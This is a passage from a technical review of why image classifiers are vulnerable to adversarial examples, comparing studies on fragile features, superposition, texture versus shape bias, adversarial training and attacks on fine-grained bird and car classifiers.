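Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause, which a footnote in their paper confirms. Their thesis was that adversarial examples will remain even after engineers fix the bugs, because the fragile features will still be in the data. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the alterations that failed to fool other networks.

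They also wrote that their fixed-rule networks had learned the invisible clue better than the visible content, which is evidence against the idea that PGD merely leaks a little of the target class into the image. This finding holds less well. Nakkiran's PGD figures are consistent with it when the attack limits the overall size of the change (33.2% on correct labels, 27.3% on shifted ones), but the order is reversed when the attack limits the change to each pixel, as the table shows.

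### How many attacks use real features?

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues estimated which kind an ordinary attack produces for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They trained four more copies of the network from different starting weights and compared the copies' average output for each image before and after the attack. They then divided the change in output by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes concerned. A value near 1 means the copies' output also shifts to a different class, so the attack has altered something they all rely on. A value near 0 means their output barely changes, so the example is a bug specific to the attacked network.

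| Budget | Successful attacks with a value below 0.1 (%), ordinary training | The same, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploit bugs at the tightest budget, but almost none do at 8/255, the budget used in most of this report's examples. This fits the first experiments, since PGD at a large budget finds features, and Nakkiran had to make a deliberate effort to find anything else.

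After a random crop, a flip or a small rotation, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while about 86% of the bugs returned to the correct label.

The copies have the same design and training as the network under attack, so any quirk that comes from the design would appear in all of them and count as a feature of the data. The 0.2% is therefore best read as the share of attacks that exploit the accidents of a single training run. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

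### Fragile responses to sensible patterns

If an ordinary attack reverses real features, those features could be artefacts of the dataset or properties of the pictured object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are properties of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A robust feature could respond to the whole dog, a larger pattern that includes the nose. A response to the nose alone is easier to disrupt, but it still detects something that any person would accept as evidence of a dog. They call such fragile responses "entangled" with robust ones.

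To test whether fragile features are related to robust ones, researchers took a network trained on mislabelled images, which should have learned only fragile features, and tested it on images built to contain only robust ones. They built each image by starting from a randomly chosen picture and adjusting its pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to, say, a picture of a dog. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the first network should do no better than chance.

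With random targets, the network scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24–31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. With the fixed rule, it scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on the ImageNet version. The fixed-rule result on CIFAR-10 is barely above chance, but it is a lower bound, because any robust feature the network has learned pushes its answers towards the wrong class. The experiment shows that some entanglement exists, but not how much of an ordinary network's fragility comes from it.

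Entanglement would also explain a puzzle in the original work. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to build a training set with only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, however, its accuracy was only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

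Crawford and colleagues found that over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 altered features that the network's copies shared, which counts against some researchers' view that this gap is evidence of a weakness that robust features cannot fix. Fragile features had returned, although the training set was supposed to exclude them. Their explanation is that a robust feature is built from many fragile ones, so a network that trains on a picture of a whole dog can still rely on the nose.

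A fragile feature therefore need not be a shortcut. For a 3 Series, it could be a slight difference in brightness along one edge of the headlight.

### Too many features in too few units

Another explanation is that the fragility comes from how a network stores its features. A layer with 500 units can represent far more than 500 properties if each property has its own direction in the space of unit activities and the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works because few properties are present in any one image, but each property that is present also slightly activates the others.

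*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the first output depends only on the first input, with weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0, …). Superposition adds small weights on the other inputs, as in (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …), so an attacker could change the first output a lot by nudging all the other inputs in the right directions. The networks' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper offers only tentative conclusions about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

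In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) proposed that superposition may cause adversarial examples. They found that toy networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its errors were smaller on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition. Nobody can yet remove superposition from a real network to test whether the adversarial examples disappear.

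In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled how much features overlapped by changing the width of a layer. They used an artificial task where the true class is always computable. When the layer had one dimension per class, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, PGD found attacks that closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks whose features were arranged similarly, and 5% of the time between other networks.

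Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores of the other eight classes, and the overlaps between classes should predict these shifts. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network when that layer has enough dimensions, though strong regularisation can make classes overlap even in a wide layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

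Their account also implies that a feature's fragility depends on the network. The same feature could be robust in one network, where its direction is well separated from those of other features, and fragile in another, where the directions overlap. A list of robust and non-robust cues, such as Borji's, would then need to specify the network that uses them.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) report the strongest evidence against superposition as a general cause of adversarial vulnerability. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. They again used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features networks represent before and after such training. On ten-class tasks, the number fell by up to 60% in small networks. It rose to as much as double on two-class tasks, and up to fourfold in the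 deep layers of a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Networks with spare capacity seem to become robust by adding features. Gorton and Lewis's result may fit this pattern, since classifying 1,000 ImageNet classes takes much of a ResNet-18's capacity. Both studies depend on how well the autoencoders recover a network's features, which is uncertain.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with fragile features. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 units, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, making them like the bold and faint patterns described earlier. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features in all four settings tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of them. But the attack budget was several times the largest value a faint feature could take, so the network could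 hardly have kept those features. The network was also reconstructing its input rather than classifying it.

### Easy rules and small margins

The margin of an image is the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, as in the last column of the first table. Small margins may also result from simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on a simple rule. If that rule separates the classes only narrowly, the network never learns the other features that would have kept them further apart.

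The network in *Gradient Starvation* that ignored one of two coordinates is an example. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one is also perfectly robust, but training with any standard loss function produces a fragile one. Only adversarial training produces the robust one. Springer and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that simplicity bias may explain why networks learn fragile features before robust ones.

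Real networks leave margin unused. Crawford and colleagues measured the average change per pixel needed to alter the features that copies of a network share. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.013 after ordinary training and 0.051 after adversarial training, or roughly 3 and 13 of the 255 steps in pixel value. The data and network design were the same, so a margin about four times as wide was possible without changing either. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

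That tradeoff suggests another explanation. Even without a bias toward simplicity, ordinary training may produce small margins because fragile features raise accuracy, as in the case where the bold pattern sometimes misleads. The measurement cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The same study tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 fell from 64% to 28%, but the change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013. The smoother network thus had fewer accidental weak spots but still relied on equally fragile features.

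The margin argument also has a gap. Training favours large, strong cues, and in the linear example the strong cue is the bold pattern, which is the robust one. Simplicity bias produces small margins only where the easiest rule relies on a small difference, and whether a texture rule does so depends on the texture.

### From "uses texture" to "is vulnerable"

Borji's claim needs three premises beyond the observation that networks use texture:

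1. **The network's response to the texture is fragile.** A change within the budget must be able to reverse it. This is plausible for the fine grain of a dog's coat and less so for the black and white stripes of a zebra, though it also depends on how the network encodes them.
2. **The response has a large say in the answer.** In the linear example, the same faint pattern was harmless at equal weight and fatal at a hundred times the weight.
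3. **The cues that would replace it are less fragile.** If a network stopped using the pattern of a BMW's grille and read the outline of the headlights from equally faint differences, an attack would succeed just as easily.

If the first two premises are true, a classifier is vulnerable. The stronger claim, that it would be safer if it relied on shape, also requires the third.

The mislabelling experiment supports the first two for features in general, since ordinary networks evidently learn fragile features and give them weight. It does not show that any of those features are textures. Springer and colleagues use the dog's nose to illustrate what a fragile feature might be, but they did not measure whether their networks used it.

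## Whether changing texture reliance changes adversarial robustness

If reliance on texture makes a network easy to attack, training it to use shape should make it harder to attack. But training a network to resist attacks won't necessarily reduce its reliance on texture, because it might learn to use the same textures in a way that small changes don't disrupt. Researchers have tried both kinds of training, mostly on ImageNet.

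### Adversarial training and texture

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, adversarially trained nine ResNet-18 networks on each of three photo datasets, varying the type and strength of the attack. They also trained an ordinary network for comparison. Because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, they deliberately underfitted a second ordinary network to make it about as inaccurate as some of the adversarially trained ones.

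They then applied style transfer to the test photographs. They measured accuracy on the stylised images using only photographs that the network had classified correctly before the change.

| Training | Caltech-256: unaltered (%) | Stylised (%) | Attacked (%) | Tiny ImageNet: unaltered (%) | Stylised (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3 | 16.8 | 0 | 72.0 | 7.3 | 0.01 |
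| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 0 | 60 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| PGD at 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 1.7 | 69.4 | 18.3 | 0.2 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 31.2 | 54.4 | 18.8 | 14.3 |

Adversarial training made the networks less sensitive to a change of texture, and lower accuracy cannot explain this, because the underfitted networks did not improve. But the two PGD rows show that classifying images with new textures and resisting attacks are separate abilities. The network trained at 1/255 did about as well on stylised images as the one trained at 8/255, yet it almost always failed under the attack used in the test, though it might have withstood a weaker one. A network trained on one-step attacks correctly classified 15.1% of the stylised Tiny ImageNet pictures, twice as many as the ordinary network, but only 0.01% of the attacked ones.

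Zhang and Zhu also drew heatmaps, which followed the objects' contours more closely after adversarial training, but heatmaps are weak evidence of what a network uses.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the comparison on the full ImageNet with three network designs. Their attacks could change an image by an L2 norm of at most 3. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all brightness values. A limit of 3 allows about two of the 255 brightness steps per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training.

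| Test (%) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on cue-conflict images | 26 → 65 | 25 → 66 | 22 → 70 |
| Unaltered ImageNet photographs | 56.5 → 39.8 | 69.8 → 43.6 | 76.1 → 57.9 |
| Attacked photographs | 0.2 → 22.3 | 0.1 → 31.2 | 0.4 → 36.1 |
| Scrambled patches | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Stylised photographs | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
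| Pure black and white | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |

The last four rows use only photographs whose originals both versions of the network classified correctly, so the general loss of accuracy doesn't distort them much. All three designs came to favour shape when the cues conflicted, and they did worse when the researchers shuffled the pieces of a picture. They mostly did better on pictures with little or no texture, but GoogLeNet got slightly worse on stylised photographs and hardly changed on black-and-white ones, although Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

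Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, found a similar gain on stylised ImageNet photographs. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 20.1%, and an ordinary one scored 11.4%. After further training on stylised images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1% respectively.

Chen and colleagues compared what single units in the networks respond to and found that adversarial training shifted them away from whole objects and towards simple features, including textures and colours. The units in the trained networks did not strongly favour either shape or texture. A network can therefore classify by shape when an image's shape and texture conflict, even though many of its units still detect texture.

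### A benchmark on which the shift disappears

Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on cue-conflict images and on REFINED-BIAS, which shows contours and surface patterns in separate pictures. On the cue-conflict images, the networks favoured shape significantly more than an ordinary ResNet-50 did (p = 0.00005). On REFINED-BIAS, they did not differ significantly from the ordinary network (p = 0.49).

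The balance between sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture stayed almost the same because both declined a little. Sensitivity to shape averaged 0.53 across the 12 networks, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network, and sensitivity to texture averaged 0.53, compared with 0.57. Shape made up 49.8% of their combined total for the ordinary network and an average of 50.2% for the other 12.

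*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports that the network trained at an L2 limit of 5, an extreme case, has a shape bias of 69% on cue-conflict images, against 21% for the ordinary network. On REFINED-BIAS, its sensitivity is 0.43 to shape and 0.50 to texture. It usually classifies by shape when the two cues conflict, but it is worse than an ordinary network at recognizing contours.

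Kim and colleagues see the null result as a success for their benchmark, because they expected adversarial training to affect neither cue. That expectation is debatable, because training on barely visible image changes can still alter a network a great deal, as Chen and colleagues' figures show. The null result also depends on the classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training significantly changed the preference (p = 0.006). They also ran two other tests. Burgert and colleagues' suppression test showed a significant change, but the test that Tartaglini and colleagues borrowed from child psychology did not.

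Adversarial training helps with silhouettes but not with contour drawings, which is still odd because both isolate shape. One possible reason is that a network that has learned to ignore fine detail would do better on silhouettes, which consist of large uniform areas, than on contour drawings, which consist of thin lines. Chen and colleagues also excluded photographs that either version of the network misclassified, while Kim and colleagues' scores include any general loss of accuracy.

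Adversarial training makes networks less dependent on the textures in stylised and cue-conflict images. The evidence on whether it makes them better at recognising shapes is mixed.

### Training for shape

The most direct test of the opposite effect is to train a network on images whose texture is useless for classification, such as the repainted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues, and then attack it. Utrera and colleagues attacked three versions of ResNet-50 with PGD at two limits on perturbation size.

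| Training images | Smaller budget (%) | Larger budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 39.6 | 25.5 |
| Both | 53.9 | 38.5 |

Training on stylised images alone made the network less accurate under attack. Much of this loss reflects lower accuracy overall, since a ResNet-50 trained this way classifies only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 76% after ordinary training. Attacks reduce the accuracy of both networks by about the same proportion. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs raised accuracy under attack slightly, by two to four percentage points.

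Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because architecture can affect both shape bias and robustness, which would make the two appear linked. The next table shows some of the networks that had no adversarial training. Its fourth column shows how well each network performs on blurred images, a measure that the next subsection explains.

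| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Unaltered photographs (%) | Coarse-detail score | Attacked at 0.5/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 76.2 | 0.63 | 18.4 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 60.2 | 0.56 | 12.3 |
| Conflicting cues, texture rewarded | 20 | 75.3 | 0.64 | 16.8 |
| Conflicting cues, shape rewarded | 28 | 76.2 | 0.66 | 25.2 |
| AugMix (blends of altered images) | 30 | 77.5 | 0.74 | 31.0 |
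| NoisyMix (similar, with added noise) | 32 | 77.1 | 0.75 | 50.7 |
| Noisy images | 51 | 67.2 | 0.79 | 48.3 |
| Modern recipe (TorchVision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 0.66 | 39.9 |

Shape bias predicts accuracy under attack poorly for the networks in the table. The network with by far the highest shape bias was the easiest to attack. The one with the lowest shape bias had more than twice the standard network's accuracy under attack. AugMix and NoisyMix gave almost the same shape bias, but their accuracies under attack differ by 20 points. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between the two measures among the networks without adversarial training.

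Two rows support the idea that relying on shape improves robustness. They come from related methods that train a network on images whose shape and texture conflict, rewarding it for naming one or the other. The network rewarded for shape was 8 points more accurate under attack than the one rewarded for texture, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered photographs. This is the closest thing in the collection to a controlled experiment, but it compares only one pair of networks, and the effect is much smaller than that of noise or adversarial training.

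The attack also used an unusually small budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the common 8/255, because ordinary networks fail completely at larger budgets. Each step was 2/255, four times the budget, so every step pushed the pixel values to the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps might have caused more errors, so the accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

Among the adversarially trained networks, shape bias and robustness appear more closely linked:

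| L2 limit in training | Shape bias (%) | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 21 | 75.8 | 18.9 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 24 | 75.6 | 46.9 | 62 |
| 0.25 | 34 | 74.1 | 61.2 | 83 |
| 1 | 48 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 91 |
| 3 | 65 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 95 |
| 5 | 69 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 96 |

Gavrikov and Keuper note that accuracy under attack peaks where shape bias is around 50%, and suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best. The last column, attacked accuracy divided by unaltered accuracy, points to a simpler explanation. Resistance keeps rising with the training budget, but the networks trained with the largest budgets make so many mistakes on ordinary photographs that they start from a lower accuracy. A stronger attack would probably move the peak towards these networks.

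Training with the tiny limit of 0.05 raised the share of accuracy kept under attack from 25% to 62%, while shape bias rose by only three points. Most of the rise in shape bias came after the networks already withstood this attack fairly well. A network can evidently become much harder to attack, at least at a small budget, while still favouring texture.

Shape bias isn't a reliable sign of robustness to other changes either. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on images in unfamiliar styles but worse on noisy ones.

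### Coarse and fine detail

Texture and shape also differ in scale. The texture of a dog's coat consists of rapid changes in brightness (high frequencies), while the dog's outline is still visible in the slow changes (low frequencies). Attacks on ImageNet classifiers mostly alter high frequencies, according to earlier work cited by Gavrikov and Keuper. A network that relied on low frequencies might therefore be harder to attack, whether or not it used shape.

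To measure this, they filtered the test photographs to keep only the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the frequency range. The coarse-detail score in the table above is the average accuracy on these images divided by the accuracy on unfiltered ones. They calculated a second score from images with only the high frequencies.

Across all 48 networks, those with higher coarse-detail scores tended to be more accurate under attack. There was also a moderate correlation among networks without adversarial training, where shape bias had not predicted robustness to attack. The network trained only on stylised images fits this pattern. Its shape bias rose to 81%, but its coarse-detail score fell from 0.63 to 0.56, and it became easier to attack.

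Chen and colleagues found a mechanism that could produce such a link. In AlexNet, adversarial training made the first-layer filters much smoother. These smooth filters removed most of the noise added to the photographs, whereas the ordinary filters passed it on. The average roughness of the filters, measured as the total difference between neighbouring weights, fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18 to 20, although that network's shape bias had increased the most, so smooth filters do not fully explain the link.

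Reliance on coarse detail does not fully account for robustness either. AugMix and NoisyMix have nearly identical coarse-detail scores but very different accuracy under attack. Networks that can use fine detail are not always less robust. The network with the highest fine-detail score, trained with PRIME, had an accuracy of 30.8% under attack, compared with 18.4% for the standard network. However, only networks that could recognise almost nothing from fine detail (high frequencies) alone reached the highest accuracies under attack.

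Adversarial training makes networks less like people in the range of noise frequencies that disrupt recognition. When researchers add noise to a picture one frequency at a time, human recognition suffers only within a band about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a band of 5.7 octaves for the standard ResNet-50 and up to 10.5 octaves for the adversarially trained ones.

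### Why backgrounds can become more influential

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on shortcuts other than texture, and gave a mathematical reason.

They analysed a linear model that predicts a number from several features, some of which determine the answer and some of which merely correlate with it. When an attacker may change the features within a budget ε, the average squared error becomes

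error under attack = c₂ · σ² + (c₁ · σ + ε · ‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the model's weights, and the way to measure it depends on the attack. If the attacker has a limit on the overall size of the change, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the limit applies to each feature separately, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

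The two-cue BMW classifier shows why this matters. Its headlight cue is +1 or −1. Suppose first that the dealer's name is an equally strong cue. The classifier can then give a 3 Series a score of 1 by putting a weight of 1 on the headlights or 0.5 on each cue. The next table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can shift the score.

| Strength of the name cue | Weight on headlights | Weight on name | Shift with an overall limit | Shift with a limit per cue |
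|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ±3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| ±3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the attacker's total change to the image is limited, using both cues is safer than using only the headlights, because the attacker has to divide that change between them. If the limit applies to each cue separately, spreading the weight across both doesn't help unless the name is the stronger cue, in which case the safest classifier uses only the name. Adversarial training can therefore favour a spurious cue because it is hard to erase.

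Moayeri and colleagues confirmed both predictions in a simulation with two relevant and three spurious features. Models that used the spurious features also did worse once the correlations changed.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained networks, covering two ResNet designs, both types of limit and five budgets for each. One test used ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds, to measure how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with an overall limit, but for only five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy with ordinary training and 18.9% when trained with the largest overall limit.

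On Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer of each network and compared its accuracy on birds against usual and unusual backgrounds. The accuracy gap grew in all ten networks trained with an overall limit and in six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. Tests that added noise to either the object or its surroundings showed a change in the same direction for the overall limit, but results for the per-pixel limit varied by dataset.

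Moayeri and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than expected on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in people's homes, but not on images with added blur or noise. They attribute this to a reliance on backgrounds. But ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so the networks could be failing because they depend on familiar outlines.

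Finally, Moayeri and colleagues created a spurious cue by giving CIFAR-10 photographs a slight red or green tint that usually matched a group of five classes. They kept the same correlation in the test images. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint was more reliable, and the tint's benefit to accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as without one. Since this shortcut made a network more robust, shortcuts do not always cause adversarial vulnerability. Some still might, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious cues behind ordinary attacks may be of a different kind from backgrounds and tints.

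### Visible changes to an image

An attacker who can alter the objects in a picture has more options than one who can only alter pixels slightly. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used the image generator BigGAN to alter objects. They generated a picture, such as one of a volcano, then adjusted the generator's internal activations until a classifier assigned the picture a randomly chosen wrong label, such as "goldfish". A person who did not know the purpose of the study checked that the picture still showed the original class.

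Early layers of the generator control coarse properties such as object shape, and late layers control fine ones such as texture. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool each classifier, so a higher number means more resistance. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
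| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (PGD) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (one-step) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Fooling the adversarially trained networks took a change 14 to 19 times as large as fooling the ordinary ResNet-50 when only fine properties could vary, but about a third as large when only coarse properties could vary. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine texture and more on coarse features, where they can still learn fragile correlations.

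The claim in their abstract that adversarial training is "counterproductive" for this kind of robustness is too sweeping. With all layers available, the adversarially trained networks withstood changes more than eight times as large as those the ordinary ResNet-50 withstood. EfficientNet did equally well without adversarial training, though it has a different design and training procedure.

Greater sensitivity to coarse changes also does not prove that a network uses a shortcut, because a classifier that identifies objects by their outline should react when the outline changes. The coarse layers can also alter the scene around the object, so the result could reflect reliance on shape, background or both.

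### Correlation, common cause and causation

Three explanations could account for the link between texture and vulnerability:

1. Reliance on texture causes vulnerability. Training that reduces it should then make a network more robust, even without attacks or noise in training. The network trained only on stylised images is strong evidence against a large effect of this kind. The pair of networks rewarded for shape or texture leaves room for a small one.
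2. Both have a common cause, such as sensitivity to faint, fine-grained patterns. Adversarial training would reduce this sensitivity, which makes attacks harder and also weakens the network's response to many textures. This would explain why the link is strong among adversarially trained networks and absent among the others, and why coarse detail predicts robustness better than shape bias does.
3. The link comes from how researchers measure it. Shape bias rises whenever a network loses the ability to recognise stylised textures, and the REFINED-BIAS scores suggest that this accounts for part of the rise.

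The second explanation fits the results best, though the third also contributes somewhat. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that their adversarially trained networks are very similar to one another and that their data can neither prove nor rule out causation.

An experiment that could decide the matter would vary the type of cue and its strength separately. Each training image would show an outline filled with a surface pattern. In some training sets only the outline would predict the class and the pattern would be random, and in others the reverse. The useful cue would have either high or low contrast, and the outlines and patterns would be equally coarse, so that frequency could not explain a difference. The two explanations then disagree about two of the four cases:

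| Useful cue | If texture causes vulnerability | If faint cues cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, high contrast | Hard to attack | Hard to attack |
| Outline, low contrast | Hard to attack | Easy to attack |
| Pattern, high contrast | Easy to attack | Hard to attack |
| Pattern, low contrast | Easy to attack | Easy to attack |

Each case would need several networks trained from different starting weights, with similar accuracy on unattacked images. Researchers would have to check that the networks use the intended cue by testing them without it, and then measure the smallest image change that alters their predictions.

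A simpler companion test would apply adversarial training to a task that only texture can solve, such as identifying fabrics from close-ups. If the network became robust, it would have done so while still relying on texture. If it could not, but a network of the same design became robust when trained the same way on outlines of equal contrast and coarseness, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that relying on texture makes networks vulnerable.

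## Attacks on fine-grained classifiers

A BMW 3 Series looks a lot like a 5 Series, so a tiny change to a photograph might make a network confuse the two even if it uses only the intended features, such as headlights and grilles. Adversarial examples for car and bird classifiers could therefore arise because the classes lie close together, even without shortcuts. If so, training a network to ignore backgrounds such as forecourts and foliage won't make it much harder to attack.

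### Similar classes are easier to confuse

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, tested the effect of similarity between species in the bird dataset CUB. They used the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to select 50 species that are hard to tell apart and 50 that are easy, and chose a third set of 50 at random. They fine-tuned the network on each set and attacked it with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the predicted class.

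| Species | Smallest change that flips the answer (% of the image's overall magnitude) | Accuracy after a shorter attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 similar | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 50 random | 1.59 | 3.7 |
| 50 distinct | 2.16 | 6.9 |

The image change needed for a successful attack was less than half as large for similar species as for distinct ones. Because the dataset and network design were the same throughout, this is better evidence than a comparison between birds and everyday objects.

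Shortcuts may still play a role when two classes are hard to separate, because "hard to separate" only means that the network's features for them are similar, whatever produced those features. Two gulls photographed over water may have similar features partly because of the water, and a gull and a woodpecker may have different features partly because their surroundings differ. In that case, spurious cues would make the distinct species harder to attack.

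Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues compared attacks on broad and narrow classes in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025), using a two-stage classifier. One VGG-16 network sorts ImageNet photographs into eight categories, such as bird, dog and vehicle, and a separate network for each category then names the exact class. DeepFool needed to alter an image by an average of 0.45% of its magnitude to change the category, but by 0.20% to change only the exact class. The difference was similar with PGD.

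Besides closeness, differences in accuracy and number of classes could also explain this. The first network was right 96% of the time and the others 78–90%, so the others' answers were probably less secure even before the attack. The others also had 49 classes on average instead of eight, which gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

Heidarizadeh and colleagues also designed an attack that changes which parts of an image a heatmap highlights. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a car to the person inside it, and the network's answer changed from "vehicle" to "clothes". Because the attack was designed to move the heatmap, this example does not show that ordinary attacks succeed by misleading the network with context.

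Attacks also tend to produce wrong labels that are close to the correct one. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 cases in which an image altered to fool one network also fooled another. When the image showed a member of the dog family, 84.6% of the wrong labels were other members of that family. For birds, 71.4% were other birds. Wrong labels spread evenly over ImageNet's other 999 classes would have given about 13% and 6%.

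Most of these attacks would therefore fail if any breed counted as correct for any dog. But they were not designed specifically to make the network label a dog as something other than a dog. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as one whose wrong label belongs to a different coarse class. A fair test of coarse-level robustness has to search for such examples.

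Training a network with fine labels can make its coarse distinctions more robust, even though the fine distinctions themselves may be easier to attack. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained some networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and others on two labels, each covering five of those classes. It then converted the first group's ten outputs into the same two-way choice. Under PGD attacks, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate, and the same was true for handwritten digits.

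### The albatross photographs

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, attribute the success of attacks to both the closeness between classes and reliance on the background. They studied two kinds of network that classify an image from its regions. An attentional pooling network gives each region a weight for each class and averages the results. ProtoPNet compares regions with learned prototypes, each representing a typical part of one class, such as a beak.

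When four photographs of black-footed albatrosses were attacked with PGD, the attentional pooling network labelled all of them as Laysan albatrosses. For both species, it gave the most weight to the beak, which looks much the same in the two birds. ProtoPNet gave various wrong answers. In one photograph it also confused similar-looking parts, and in another it matched a wing to a prototype of a beak. In the other two, the attack activated a background prototype, such as one for water.

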